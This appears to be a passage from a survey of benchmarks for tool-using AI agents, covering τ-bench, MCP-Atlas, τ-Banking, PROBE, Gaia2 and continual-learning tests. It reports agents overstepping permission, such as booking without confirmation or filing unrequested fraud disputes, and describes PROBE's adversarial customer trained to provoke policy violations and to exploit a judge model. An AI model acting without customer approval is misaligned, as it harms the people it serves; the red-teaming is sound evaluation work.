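| Which tool to call | `search_direct_flight` | `search_onestop_flight` |
| Which arguments to give | One paid bag, because the customer's membership covers the other | Two paid bags |
| How to read the result | Take the cheapest flight with seats left | Take a cheaper flight that is full |
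| Whether the rules allow the call | Wait for a yes before calling `book_reservation` | Book as soon as the search returns |

Suppose the agent makes only the last mistake, and calls `book_reservation` with the right passenger, flight, payment card and number of bags. Like the unconfirmed cancellation in the shop, this booking passes a database check, and it would also pass a scorer that compares calls, because the call is correctly formed. But the agent has spent the customer's money without permission. If the cheapest fare was a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow passengers to change, the customer might have refused it on hearing the details.

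Software can enforce some rules. In τ-bench, paying with a card that isn't in the customer's profile produces an error. The software doesn't check the bag allowance, so the agent has to work it out from the policy. An airline could also build `book_reservation` so that it won't run without a recorded confirmation. The agent would no longer have to remember that rule, but a benchmark built this way would be a weaker test of whether the agent follows rules.

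### Comparing a call with an answer key

The simplest test gives a model a request and some function descriptions, then compares its call with a correct one. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patil and colleagues described in 2025, compares the function name, the argument names and their values. In the flight example, a call that lists the destination before the origin should pass, because its names and values match the reference. A call that swaps the two airports should fail, even though it would run without an error.

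This kind of test is easy to run because nothing has to be executed, and it shows which part of the call was wrong. But it needs a list of acceptable calls, and many real requests have several good first steps. For example, an agent might reasonably look up the customer's membership before searching for flights. Comparing a single call also can't show whether the agent would understand the result or had permission to act. Yao and colleagues noted in 2024 that in the Berkeley tests the user supplied all the necessary information in a single instruction. The Berkeley leaderboard has since added multi-turn and agentic tests, which cover some of what a single call can't show.

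### Real servers and unneeded tools

Agents increasingly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface to programs called servers, each of which offers a set of related tools. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks that use 36 real servers, including ones for GitHub, Slack, weather and financial data, with 220 tools in total. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, but a correct solution needs only 2 to 8, and the rest are distractors that do similar things. The request never names a tool, and 98.6% of tasks require at least two servers.

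Scoring depends only on the final answer, not on the calls. Each task has a list of facts that the answer should contain, 4.7 on average, and a language model awards 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. The attempt passes if the average score is at least 0.75. An agent can use an unusual sequence of calls without losing credit, but it can also pass with one of four facts missing.

The researchers tested 20 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used an automated diagnosis to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. The last four columns of the table show each cause's share of a model's failures.

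| Model | Tasks passed | No call | Wrong tool | Malformed arguments | Failed to recover from an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% | 1.6% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 9.2% | 3.4% | 13.9% | 10.8% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
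| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 25.7% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| All 20 models | – | 10.5% | 9.0% | 6.9% | 10.3% |

o3 Pro is a strong reasoning model, but it made no call in 40.1% of its failures, or about 22% of all tasks. For Muse Spark the equivalent figure is about 0.3% of tasks. o3 Pro's low score thus says little about how well it uses tools once it starts, since much of the trouble came from the decision whether to call one.

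The four causes in the table account for 36.7% of failures. Bandi and colleagues call the other 63.3% "cognitive", a group that includes misunderstanding the task, stopping too early and combining results wrongly. The mix of causes changes with newer models. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41.4% of its failures, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5.5. But combining results wrongly accounted for 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures.

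The split between tool failures and cognitive failures depends partly on definitions. The researchers count misreading a tool's response as cognitive, whereas in the flight example it is part of using the tool. An agent may also pick the wrong tool because it misunderstood the request, yet the diagnosis assigns only one main cause. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that strong models' remaining failures are mostly not malformed calls, so testing only the format of calls would miss most of them.

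### A written policy and a simulated customer

Unlike *MCP-Atlas*, τ-bench gives the agent a customer to question and a company policy to obey. In the first τ-bench results, from 2024, GPT-4o had the best pass@1, 61.2% on the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% on the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. The airline scores from this period are especially rough, because 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

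Yao and colleagues read 40 shop conversations in which GPT-4o failed. They attributed four failures to mistakes in the customer's instruction and the other 36 to the agent.

- In 55% of the 36, the agent gave a wrong argument or told the customer something wrong or incomplete. One customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent failed to find the one lamp in the inventory that fitted.
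- In 25%, it made the wrong kind of decision, often by overlooking a rule. The shop allows one exchange per order, so an agent that immediately exchanges the first of two items can't exchange the second.
- In 19%, it did only part of the job. One customer wanted an address corrected on every order, and the agent stopped after checking one.

Removing the written policy from the agent's prompt lowered GPT-4o's score in the shop only slightly, from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there must have come from using the tools in a commonsense way. On airline tasks, where the rules about bags, fares and refunds are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A high score in the shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow an unfamiliar company's rules. GPT-3.5's airline score barely changed, from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests it had made little use of the policy in the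 first place.

### Sharing control with the customer

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. But when a real customer calls a phone company about a fault, the customer has the phone and the support agent can't touch it. In June 2025, Barres and others released τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, count 13 tools for the telecom agent and 30 for its customer. The agent has to choose an action, explain it well enough for the customer to carry it out, and use the customer's report to decide what to try next. A failed task could mean that the agent misdiagnosed the fault or gave poor directions.

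These domains have since become too easy to separate the best models. According to Sierra's *τ-Knowledge*, leading models in 2026 routinely exceed 80% pass@1 on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, responded in March 2026 with τ³-Bench. It corrects faulty tasks in the older domains and adds spoken conversations and a banking domain, τ-Banking, which is built on the τ-Knowledge framework.

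### Finding the rules and the tools in a bank's documents

The earlier benchmarks put the whole policy in the agent's prompt. In τ-Banking, introduced in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the rules are spread over 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. Its 97 tasks each require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't perform the action.

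One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the two requests in the order the customer mentioned them will have the second one rejected. Both calls would be correctly formed, but the agent has to combine two policies to know when the second is allowed.

The researchers compared several ways of searching the documents. An embedding search finds passages similar in meaning to the query, a keyword search matches the query's words, and a command line lets the agent look through the documents as files. In another version, they gave the agent exactly the documents it needed. The table gives pass@1 in March 2026.

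| Model | Documents supplied | Embedding search (Qwen3) | Keyword search | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 24.7% | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 19.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 17.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 12.9% | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 11.6% |

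GPT-5.2 with high reasoning did best when agents had to search for documents, but Claude Opus 4.5 was better at using documents once it had them. Even with the documents supplied, every model failed at least 60% of the time, so poor searching can't be the only problem. GPT-5.2 also took about nine times as long as Opus to complete tasks using the command line.

Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. For instance, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. About 14.5% involved products whose terms affect each other, and about 5% involved doing things in the wrong order. In about 4%, the agent believed a customer without checking. When one customer claimed that all disputes had been approved, many agents issued the credits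 even though the bank's system had just shown that a dispute was still under review.

Sierra reports a pass^4 of 9.3% for GPT-5.2 with the command line. Shi and colleagues' highest pass^4 without supplying the documents was 13.4%, from the same model with embedding search. The best search method therefore depends on whether a bank cares more about average success or consistency, although the difference in pass^4 is only about four of the 97 tasks.

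### Newer scores on the banking tasks

By August 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had reached a pass@1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% in Sierra's tests, which let each model choose its own search method. Dividing pass^4 by pass@1 gives the chance that a model that succeeds at a task once would also succeed on three more attempts. This chance was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5, so the newer model was more consistent as well as more accurate. GPT-5.5 also made fewer searches per task (9.1 compared with 19.4), used more precise queries, and searched again when the customer mentioned something new.

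Sierra found that many agents completed the requested actions and then took others without permission. For example, an agent might order a replacement card and file a fraud dispute that the customer never asked for. The database check detects this because the extra dispute changes the final state.

The newest scores, from late 2026, are on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that independently runs other developers' benchmarks. Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, Grok 4.6 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 50.5%. The original benchmark has 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third place is less than one task. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a revised version of the tasks in August, so its scores are an uncertain measure of how much models have improved since March.

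Claude Opus 4.5 scored 39.7% with the documents supplied. This was the limit of the models available in March 2026, though people have described it as a ceiling of about 40%. In the new scores, later models appear to have passed it while still searching for the documents themselves. About half of the attempts still fail, and this leaderboard doesn't show how often the best models would succeed four times in a row.

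### Harder tasks in the same shop and airline

A score above 80% on the older domains could mean that agents have mastered customer service, or just that the designers wrote similar tasks. Designers usually invent a customer's story and then work out which calls would solve it. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, reversed this order. Their method, TASTE, generates a task in four steps:

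1. A statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool on the basis of the few before it. A language model judges whether each sequence could solve a realistic request, and these judgments update the statistical model. It learns, for example, that agents don't modify a reservation after cancelling it.
2. A clustering program groups 2,000 candidate sequences by similarity and picks a typical one from each group.
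3. A language model writes a customer and database records to fit the sequence. An agent with partial hints then attempts the task to check that it is solvable.
4. The method makes the task harder by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative, and by adding misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

The resulting benchmark, τᶜ-Bench, has 50 airline, 114 shop and 114 telecom tasks and more than doubles the number of distinct tool combinations. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 to 0.94 on the original τ²-bench domains but 0.28 to 0.61 on the new tasks.

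Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on the older tasks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. The size of the drop alone doesn't show that agents struggle with unfamiliar tool combinations, because the last step also deliberately made the customers less helpful. Comparing scores on the same tasks before and after that step would separate the two effects. The solvability check confirms only that an agent can reach the expected database. When a customer is vague, a sensible agent might reach a different database that would suit the customer just as well.

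### When the customer asks something else

The shop's customers can make several requests, but a single score covers the whole conversation. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami and colleagues score each request separately. The benchmark has 2,620 problems and covers 11,004 functions of online services, and the agent gets an average of 26.5 functions per problem. Each conversation has a deliberately vague opening request and two follow-ups that a simulated user writes in response to the agent's answers. In one problem, the user asks when a big game is taking place, and the agent has to find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October before it can pick a function.

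The best of nine agents fulfilled 69.6% of the individual requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of conversations. If success on each request had been independent and equally likely, it would have completed all three in 0.696³, or 34%, of conversations. The successes therefore clustered slightly in the same conversations. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from requiring all three requests to succeed, and would exist even if agents didn't become confused as conversations grew longer.

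All nine models scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening request, so continuing a conversation may add some difficulty. But the simulated user chooses the follow-ups, and they may be harder questions. The language model that judges success is also given only the part of the conversation that belongs to the current request, so it may lack the evidence when an agent correctly reuses something it found earlier. Many of the online services' responses are simulated as well. *ToolTurns* offers a much wider range of tools than τ-bench, but its results are less certain.

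Gholami and colleagues also graded the quality of each conversation on criteria including consistency, relevance and efficiency. Models could rank very differently on quality than on completed requests, so a company that chose a model by the quality of its conversations could pick one that completes fewer requests.

### Searching for broken rules

An agent that books flights without asking for confirmation can complete every task, so evaluators have to measure compliance separately from success. For *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a flight-booking service with 8 tools and 20 policies, including quoting prices only in US dollars, protecting passenger data and getting confirmation before changing anything. After each conversation, checks examine the full trajectory, including tool calls the customer never sees.

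Programs can check 16 of the policies, for instance by comparing the destination in a call with a list of restricted places. During training, a language model helped judge compliance with the other four. One of these requires explicit confirmation, and whether a customer has agreed can depend on the meaning of their reply. For example, an agent shouldn't treat "Sounds good, but what does the second bag cost?" as permission to book, even though it contains something like a yes.

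A fixed set of conversations may never reach the situations in which an agent breaks a rule. The researchers therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a customer who looks for violations. This model earned more reward when the agent committed a serious violation or broke a rule it had not broken before, and lost reward for behaving unlike a customer. The agent under test was Qwen3-30B-A3B.

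| Simulated customers | Policies the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Random scenarios | 5% |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 35% |
| Best trained auditor | 60% |

When the researchers rescored the conversations using only fixed rules, the trained auditors still exposed violations of 55% of the policies, compared with 5% for a fixed set of test conversations. This second comparison is more convincing because the auditors had learned during training to exploit the language model's judgments.

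These figures measure how many rules the agent *can* be led to break. An ordinary customer isn't trying to cause a violation, so an agent that breaks 12 of 20 policies in an audit might still treat nearly all customers properly. The tested agent is also far weaker than the leading models of 2026. But the gap between 5% and 55% shows that a clean result on scripted conversations can be a poor guarantee of compliance.

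Designers can also include rule compliance in the score. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis added to its main index in September 2026, measures the share of a business task's objectives that an agent completes without violating a guardrail. An agent therefore gains nothing by breaking a rule to reach a goal, as long as the benchmark checks for that rule.

### How far a simulated user stands in for a person

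Most of these results depend on a language model that plays the customer. Simulating the customer cost about $0.23 per shop task in 2024, which makes repeated trials affordable, and the model can phrase the same request differently each time. Pass^8 would be hard to measure without simulation. But a simulated customer can be a poor substitute for a real one if it departs from its instructions, or if those instructions don't resemble how people behave.

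Simulated customers in τ-Banking seem to depart from their instructions fairly rarely. Two annotators with customer-service experience read 194 conversations and found only four with a user error that could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. The customers' scripts are tighter than those in the original τ-bench. For instance, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer must say that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

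Simulators in more open conversations need more supervision. In *ToolTurns*, a language model checks each message before the simulated user sends it and rewrites it if it finds a fault, such as an invented fact. In one test it rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages. The rewriting led to 41.2% fewer defects of the kind that fixed rules could detect, and human judges preferred the revised message in 63.3% of 120 comparisons.

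Neither test shows that real customers would behave like the simulated ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users lack the range of expertise, local expressions and ungrammatical or ambiguous messages found among real people. τ-bench's customers can also be too trusting, as in the lamp conversation, where the customer accepted the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers do this too, and that an agent should be able to serve them.

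The bigger limitation may be that each shop or airline customer has a fixed goal. A customer who follows the instructions will approve the one correct booking, so asking for confirmation can help an agent catch its own mistakes but can never lead a satisfied customer to reconsider. Real people change their minds when they see the total price, so in the flight example, confirmation is more useful to a real airline than to an agent trying to earn a high score.

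Simulated users may make agents look better or worse than they are. A polite customer who states every preference clearly makes the work easier, while the evasive customers in τᶜ-Bench may be harder than average. Evaluators could test this by having people play the same customers from the same instructions, then comparing the agents' success rates and rankings. To test whether the instructions are realistic, they would also need conversations with customers who have their own problems to solve.

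In spoken conversations, the customer's behaviour and circumstances can greatly affect an agent's results. In τ-Voice, the spoken part of τ³-Bench, simulated callers interrupt, have accents and phone from noisy places over bad connections. Sierra tested voice agents from three companies in March 2026. The agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, but only 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Text agents without reasoning completed about 54%, and those with reasoning about 85%. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or email address and couldn't identify the customer. By May 2026, Barres reported that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text agents that don't reason.

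## Adaptation: changed conditions and learning from experience

In most environments described so far, nothing changes unless the agent or a simulated customer acts. Real workplaces change by themselves, and employers expect people to do their jobs better after six months than on the first day. "Adaptation" can refer to three separate abilities: reacting to an event during a task, replacing outdated knowledge, and improving over a series of tasks.

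Suppose the shop's agent books a courier every afternoon. One day the courier cancels at the last minute, and the agent reacts by finding another. Later, the courier's booking form starts to require weights in grams instead of kilograms, and the agent has to update what it knows about the form. The warehouse also closes at three on Fridays, which nobody has told the agent. It should learn this from its first rejected booking and ask for an earlier pickup the following Friday.

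An agent that starts each day with an empty memory can handle cancellations perfectly but never learn the warehouse's hours. Every Friday it requests a pickup at four, reads the rejection and moves the pickup to two. Because it successfully reschedules each time, a benchmark that scored each Friday separately would give it a perfect score, even though it had made the same mistake 52 times in a year.

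A score after a change doesn't measure any of these abilities without a comparison.

| Ability | Comparison needed | What the comparison rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacting to events | The same task with and without the event | The agent couldn't do the task anyway |
| Replacing outdated knowledge | The same series of tasks with changing rules and with fixed ones (a "stationary" version) | The tasks were hard even without a change |
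| Learning from experience | The same agent on the same tasks, with its memory kept and with it erased | The later tasks were easier, or the model already knew what to do |

### Events that arrive while the agent works

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. In one scenario, the user plans to view a property with a friend and wants the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In another, the agent has to ask several colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes.

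These environments are asynchronous, so events happen on the simulation's own schedule and the clock keeps running while the model reasons. If an agent sends the messages at noon and then thinks for ten minutes, its cab order will be late even if its reasoning is good.

The scorer compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message or editing the calendar, with a reference list written by a person. It does not check reading or searching. To pass, the agent must take all the listed actions with the right details, after the events they depend on and within any time limits. If the agent moved the viewing before Kaida replied, it would fail even if it had guessed the new time correctly, whereas a check of the final calendar would pass it. On 450 human-labelled trajectories, this scorer agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

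When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best pass@1, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive scenarios. Kimi-K2 led the open-weight models with 21%. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Newer models will probably still face the tradeoff between careful reasoning and speed, because reasoning longer before acting takes more time.

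Gaia2 provides only part of the comparison in the table above. One set of 160 scenarios has a "noise" version, with random tool errors and irrelevant events such as spam, so evaluators can measure how much these disturbances reduce performance. The scenarios that test adaptability and timing have no matching version without the event. An agent that fails to move Kaida's viewing may have missed her message, or may be unable to edit a calendar entry. Running the scenario again with the new time in the user's original request would distinguish between these explanations.

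### New versions of the same environment

Testing whether agents can replace outdated knowledge requires an environment that changes while staying recognizably the same. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds chains of versions from existing tasks. It starts with 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and keeps each task's goal while changing the conditions. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a page called `hello.html` on port 8080, but successive versions change how it deploys the page, which folder the server reads, who may write to the files and which branch it must use.

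Each version inherits the changes made before it, and a reference solution has to pass every version's tests. The first set has 441 command-line tasks, usually five to a chain. A second set follows the real history of software projects, with one new feature or fix at each step, and a third follows a user's changing preferences through long conversations. Xu and colleagues report step accuracy, the share of single versions solved, and chain accuracy, the share of chains in which the agent solves every version. Accuracy averaged 39.6% across the three sets.

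This average doesn't show how much trouble the changes caused. In the command-line tasks, the agent gets instructions and files for the current version, and nothing changes while it works. An agent with no memory of the earlier versions could solve every task, so a low score may mean only that the tasks are hard. The fall from step accuracy to chain accuracy is also partly arithmetic, as it was for the three-request conversations in *ToolTurns*.

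The experiment with memory is more informative. Many memory systems keep only the latest state, so a new permission rule overwrites the old one, even if the old rule still applies to an earlier release. EvoMem also stores what each note said before and after a change, why it changed, and the evidence for the change. It raised average accuracy by 1.5 points and chain accuracy by 3.7. These small gains suggest that overwritten notes explain only a little of the failure.

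Writing each new version by hand is slow. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, automate the work with a framework called ProEvolve, which represents an online shop or an airline as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, such as a user's ID or an order's ID, and the edges are relations between them or tools that lead from one to the next. A language model proposes one of three kinds of edit:

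- Adding an ability, such as paying in instalments, which needs new data about payment plans, new tools, and links to the existing checkout.
- Adding a shortcut. If an agent previously had to go from the user to the orders and from the orders to the products, a new tool might return the purchase history directly.
- Removing a tool or a piece of data, while leaving another route to the goal where the task requires one.

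The framework then updates the code, data and tests to match the edited graph, and discards versions that fail its checks. It produced 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of the airline with 300 tasks. Tool names may differ between versions, so the scorer checks whether the agent obtained the facts each stage of the task required, not which exact calls it made.

The three edits would expose different faults in an agent's memory. If someone adds a shortcut to a customer's purchases, an agent that remembers the old route can still use it and only wastes a few tool calls. If the old route is removed, following it causes an error. Li and colleagues found that memory methods designed for unchanging environments often reduced tool calls but also lowered the share of work completed after changes. An evaluator who measured only efficiency would have counted these methods as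 an improvement.

### Rules that change without notice

An agent has to notice a change before it can respond to it. In the tests of outdated personal memories, a new message supplied the evidence of a change. In the household planning tasks, the constraints were fixed, and the agent discovered them when its plan broke them. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules themselves without telling the agent.

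Each of the 256 test episodes gives the agent a series of cases from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, and four actions that range from weak to strong. For example, an agent responding to security alerts might start with cases where many failed logins call for a stronger response and an old account calls for a weaker one. Partway through, failed logins stop mattering, the amount of downloaded data matters instead, and an old account now calls for a stronger response. In every change in the benchmark, one factor replaces another and the effect of a third reverses.

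The agent receives the cases in small batches. Before each batch, it can invent test cases and see how well each of the four actions would work on them. Without these tests, it can detect a change only by a fall in its rewards. The main score, calibrated accuracy, is 0 for choosing at random and 100 for always choosing the best action. The last column of the table shows how well the agent could state what had changed.

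| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Test cases tried | Recognition of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

Wang and colleagues also ran a stationary version in which the rules never changed. Accuracy was an average of 6.2 points higher across eight models, and 14.7 points higher for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The weakest models gained less than a point because they had hardly learned the original rules. Without the stationary version, their low scores could be mistaken for a failure to adapt.

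The 6.2-point figure is an average over whole episodes, including the cases before the change. In the first batch after the change, the six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points. None fully recovered, and in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. GPT-6 Sol also dropped after the change and never fully recovered, yet it scored almost the same overall in the stationary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was already near its ceiling, but that doesn't explain why the drop barely affected its average.

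Agents described the rules identically before and after the change in 36% of the episodes where the researchers could compare the two descriptions. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than at noticing that a familiar one now worked the other way. They identified only the new factor in 17.7% of episodes and only the reversal in 4.1%.

Making agents run more tests lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average. Letting them keep the record of completed cases, which the harness normally deletes, raised it by 9.4 points. The models could therefore learn much from evidence already available to them, but chose uninformative tests when they had to collect it themselves. Deleting the record is a design choice, though, and an ordinary workplace agent could usually look at its past cases.

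### Measuring the gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison with erased memory to measure learning over a series of tasks. In one of its six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. An agent that learns how the database is organized should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through the questions, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

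Each system runs once with its memory intact and once with every question treated as its first. Its gain is the difference between the two, as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

If an agent scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%. Subtracting the score without memory removes what the model could already do and cancels out differences in difficulty between early and late questions.

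The table shows seven of the twelve systems. Reward is on a scale where GPT-5.4 without memory scores 0 and the maximum is 100%.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost of a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
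| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15 |

Gain and reward can lead to different conclusions about a system. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with experience but still earned a lower reward than GPT-5.4 did with no experience. A company would care about the reward, while a researcher who wants to know whether a system learns needs the gain.

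Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history in context works better than using systems built to manage memory. That holds for ACE and for the notepads in most comparisons, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full history had practically the same gain, with margins of error of 5.9 and 9.1 points. This benchmark also favors the full history because each series has only tens of questions and usually fits in the context, whereas an agent that works for a year will eventually have to leave out some of its history.

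The gains varied by domain. The best system clearly learned from experience in forecasting sales and tracking which radio channels were in use. It learned almost nothing in poker, software engineering or a series of epidemiological studies. In the epidemiological studies, false correlations seemed to mislead every system. On the database questions, much of the gain came from avoiding complete failures, which were common without memory, rather than from steady improvement.

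*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same control on series of 100 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, agents received feedback and could write or revise "skills", reusable instructions for later tasks. On tasks where both runs produced a valid answer, experience helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy on questions with one short correct answer rose from 32% to 86%. A gain this large may partly reflect learning the expected answer format rather than medical knowledge.

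The researchers also tested agents that kept their history but wrote no skills, using two models in three domains. Averaging their results gives a reward of 0.47 with no experience and 0.57 with history, whether or not the agents also wrote skills. Skills helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats but tended to hurt performance on open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than the others and reused them less.

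### Gains from memory, losses after a change

ReScopeBench combines erased memory with unannounced changes. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and hospital appointments. Agents had to discover how each application was organized and which rules applied. They then made 26 changes without telling the agents. For example, a delivery directory might move while the delivery policy stayed the same, so an agent should correct its notes on the directory and keep those on the policy.

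| Model | Memory erased | Memory kept | First task after a change, memory kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |

These gains are far larger than those in Continual Learning Bench, partly because the researchers limited lookups in each task so that an agent couldn't rediscover everything. Memory would help less in an application where agents can look things up freely. The comparison still shows that current agents can carry useful knowledge from one task to the next.

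Scores fell sharply at each change and then recovered at different speeds. By the fourth task, the advantage from memory had returned to its old level when the designers had moved or reorganized data, but it was still almost 9 points lower when they had changed which tools could complete an operation.

Huang and colleagues also read the agents' notes. They picked out 487 cases in which a model's notes had been right about everything that was about to change, so any later error had to come from revision. After the first affected task, the agents had correctly recorded only 21% of the replacement information, which rose to 65% after four tasks. They kept 88% to 91% of the information that was still valid. The agents were much better at preserving correct notes than at updating outdated ones, although some tasks may not have revealed the new information immediately. Even when the notes were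 right, agents sometimes failed the task.

### Five assignments in a row

More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026). Each task is a ladder of five assignments in the same job. In one ladder, an engineer's team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes the team is missing, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets the result through a security review, and writes a notice for customers.

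An assignment averages about 27 criteria, and the agent must meet every one to unlock the next level. If it fails, all the remaining levels of that ladder count as failures. In one run, agents had a single attempt at each level. In the other, an agent could revise its work once after learning which category of criteria it had missed.

| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | One attempt | Feedback and one revision |
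| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed level 1 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Passed levels 1–3 | 37.5% | 39.2% |
| Passed all five levels | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of all 600 levels passed | 42.2% | 47.7% |

This was the best of 17 systems. Most of its apparent decline over the course of a ladder comes from the scoring. With feedback, it passed the first level on 103 ladders, the second on 68, the third on 47, the fourth on 40 and the fifth on 28. In total, it attempted 378 levels and passed 286, or 76%. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each level would finish all five about 25% of the time, close to the actual 23.3%. The later levels may be harder, since the agent reached them only on ladders where it had passed every earlier level, but the low completion rate isn't evidence that it stopped learning.

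Feedback and revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points across the 17 systems, but this gain measures the value of a second attempt with a hint and isn't evidence that the agents learned. The CLE Team notes that isolating what agents carry from one task to another would require a matched run that resets the harness before each task, which it didn't include. Such a run would still leave the files from earlier levels in place, and later assignments often need them as input. Access to these files helps an agent complete a task but doesn't make it more skilled.

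### Whether notes count as learning

None of these experiments changed the models themselves. The knowledge that agents gained was in text that the harness stored and later put back in front of the model. Whether that counts as learning depends on what is supposed to have learned. *Continual Learning Exam* offers a definition broad enough to include both possibilities:

(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*)

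*θ* stands for the model's parameters, *s* for the state the harness stores (memories, skills and other records), and *e* for the new experience. The update *U* can change the parameters, the stored state or both. In the tests above, the parameters stay fixed (*θ*′ = *θ*), so experience changes only *s*.

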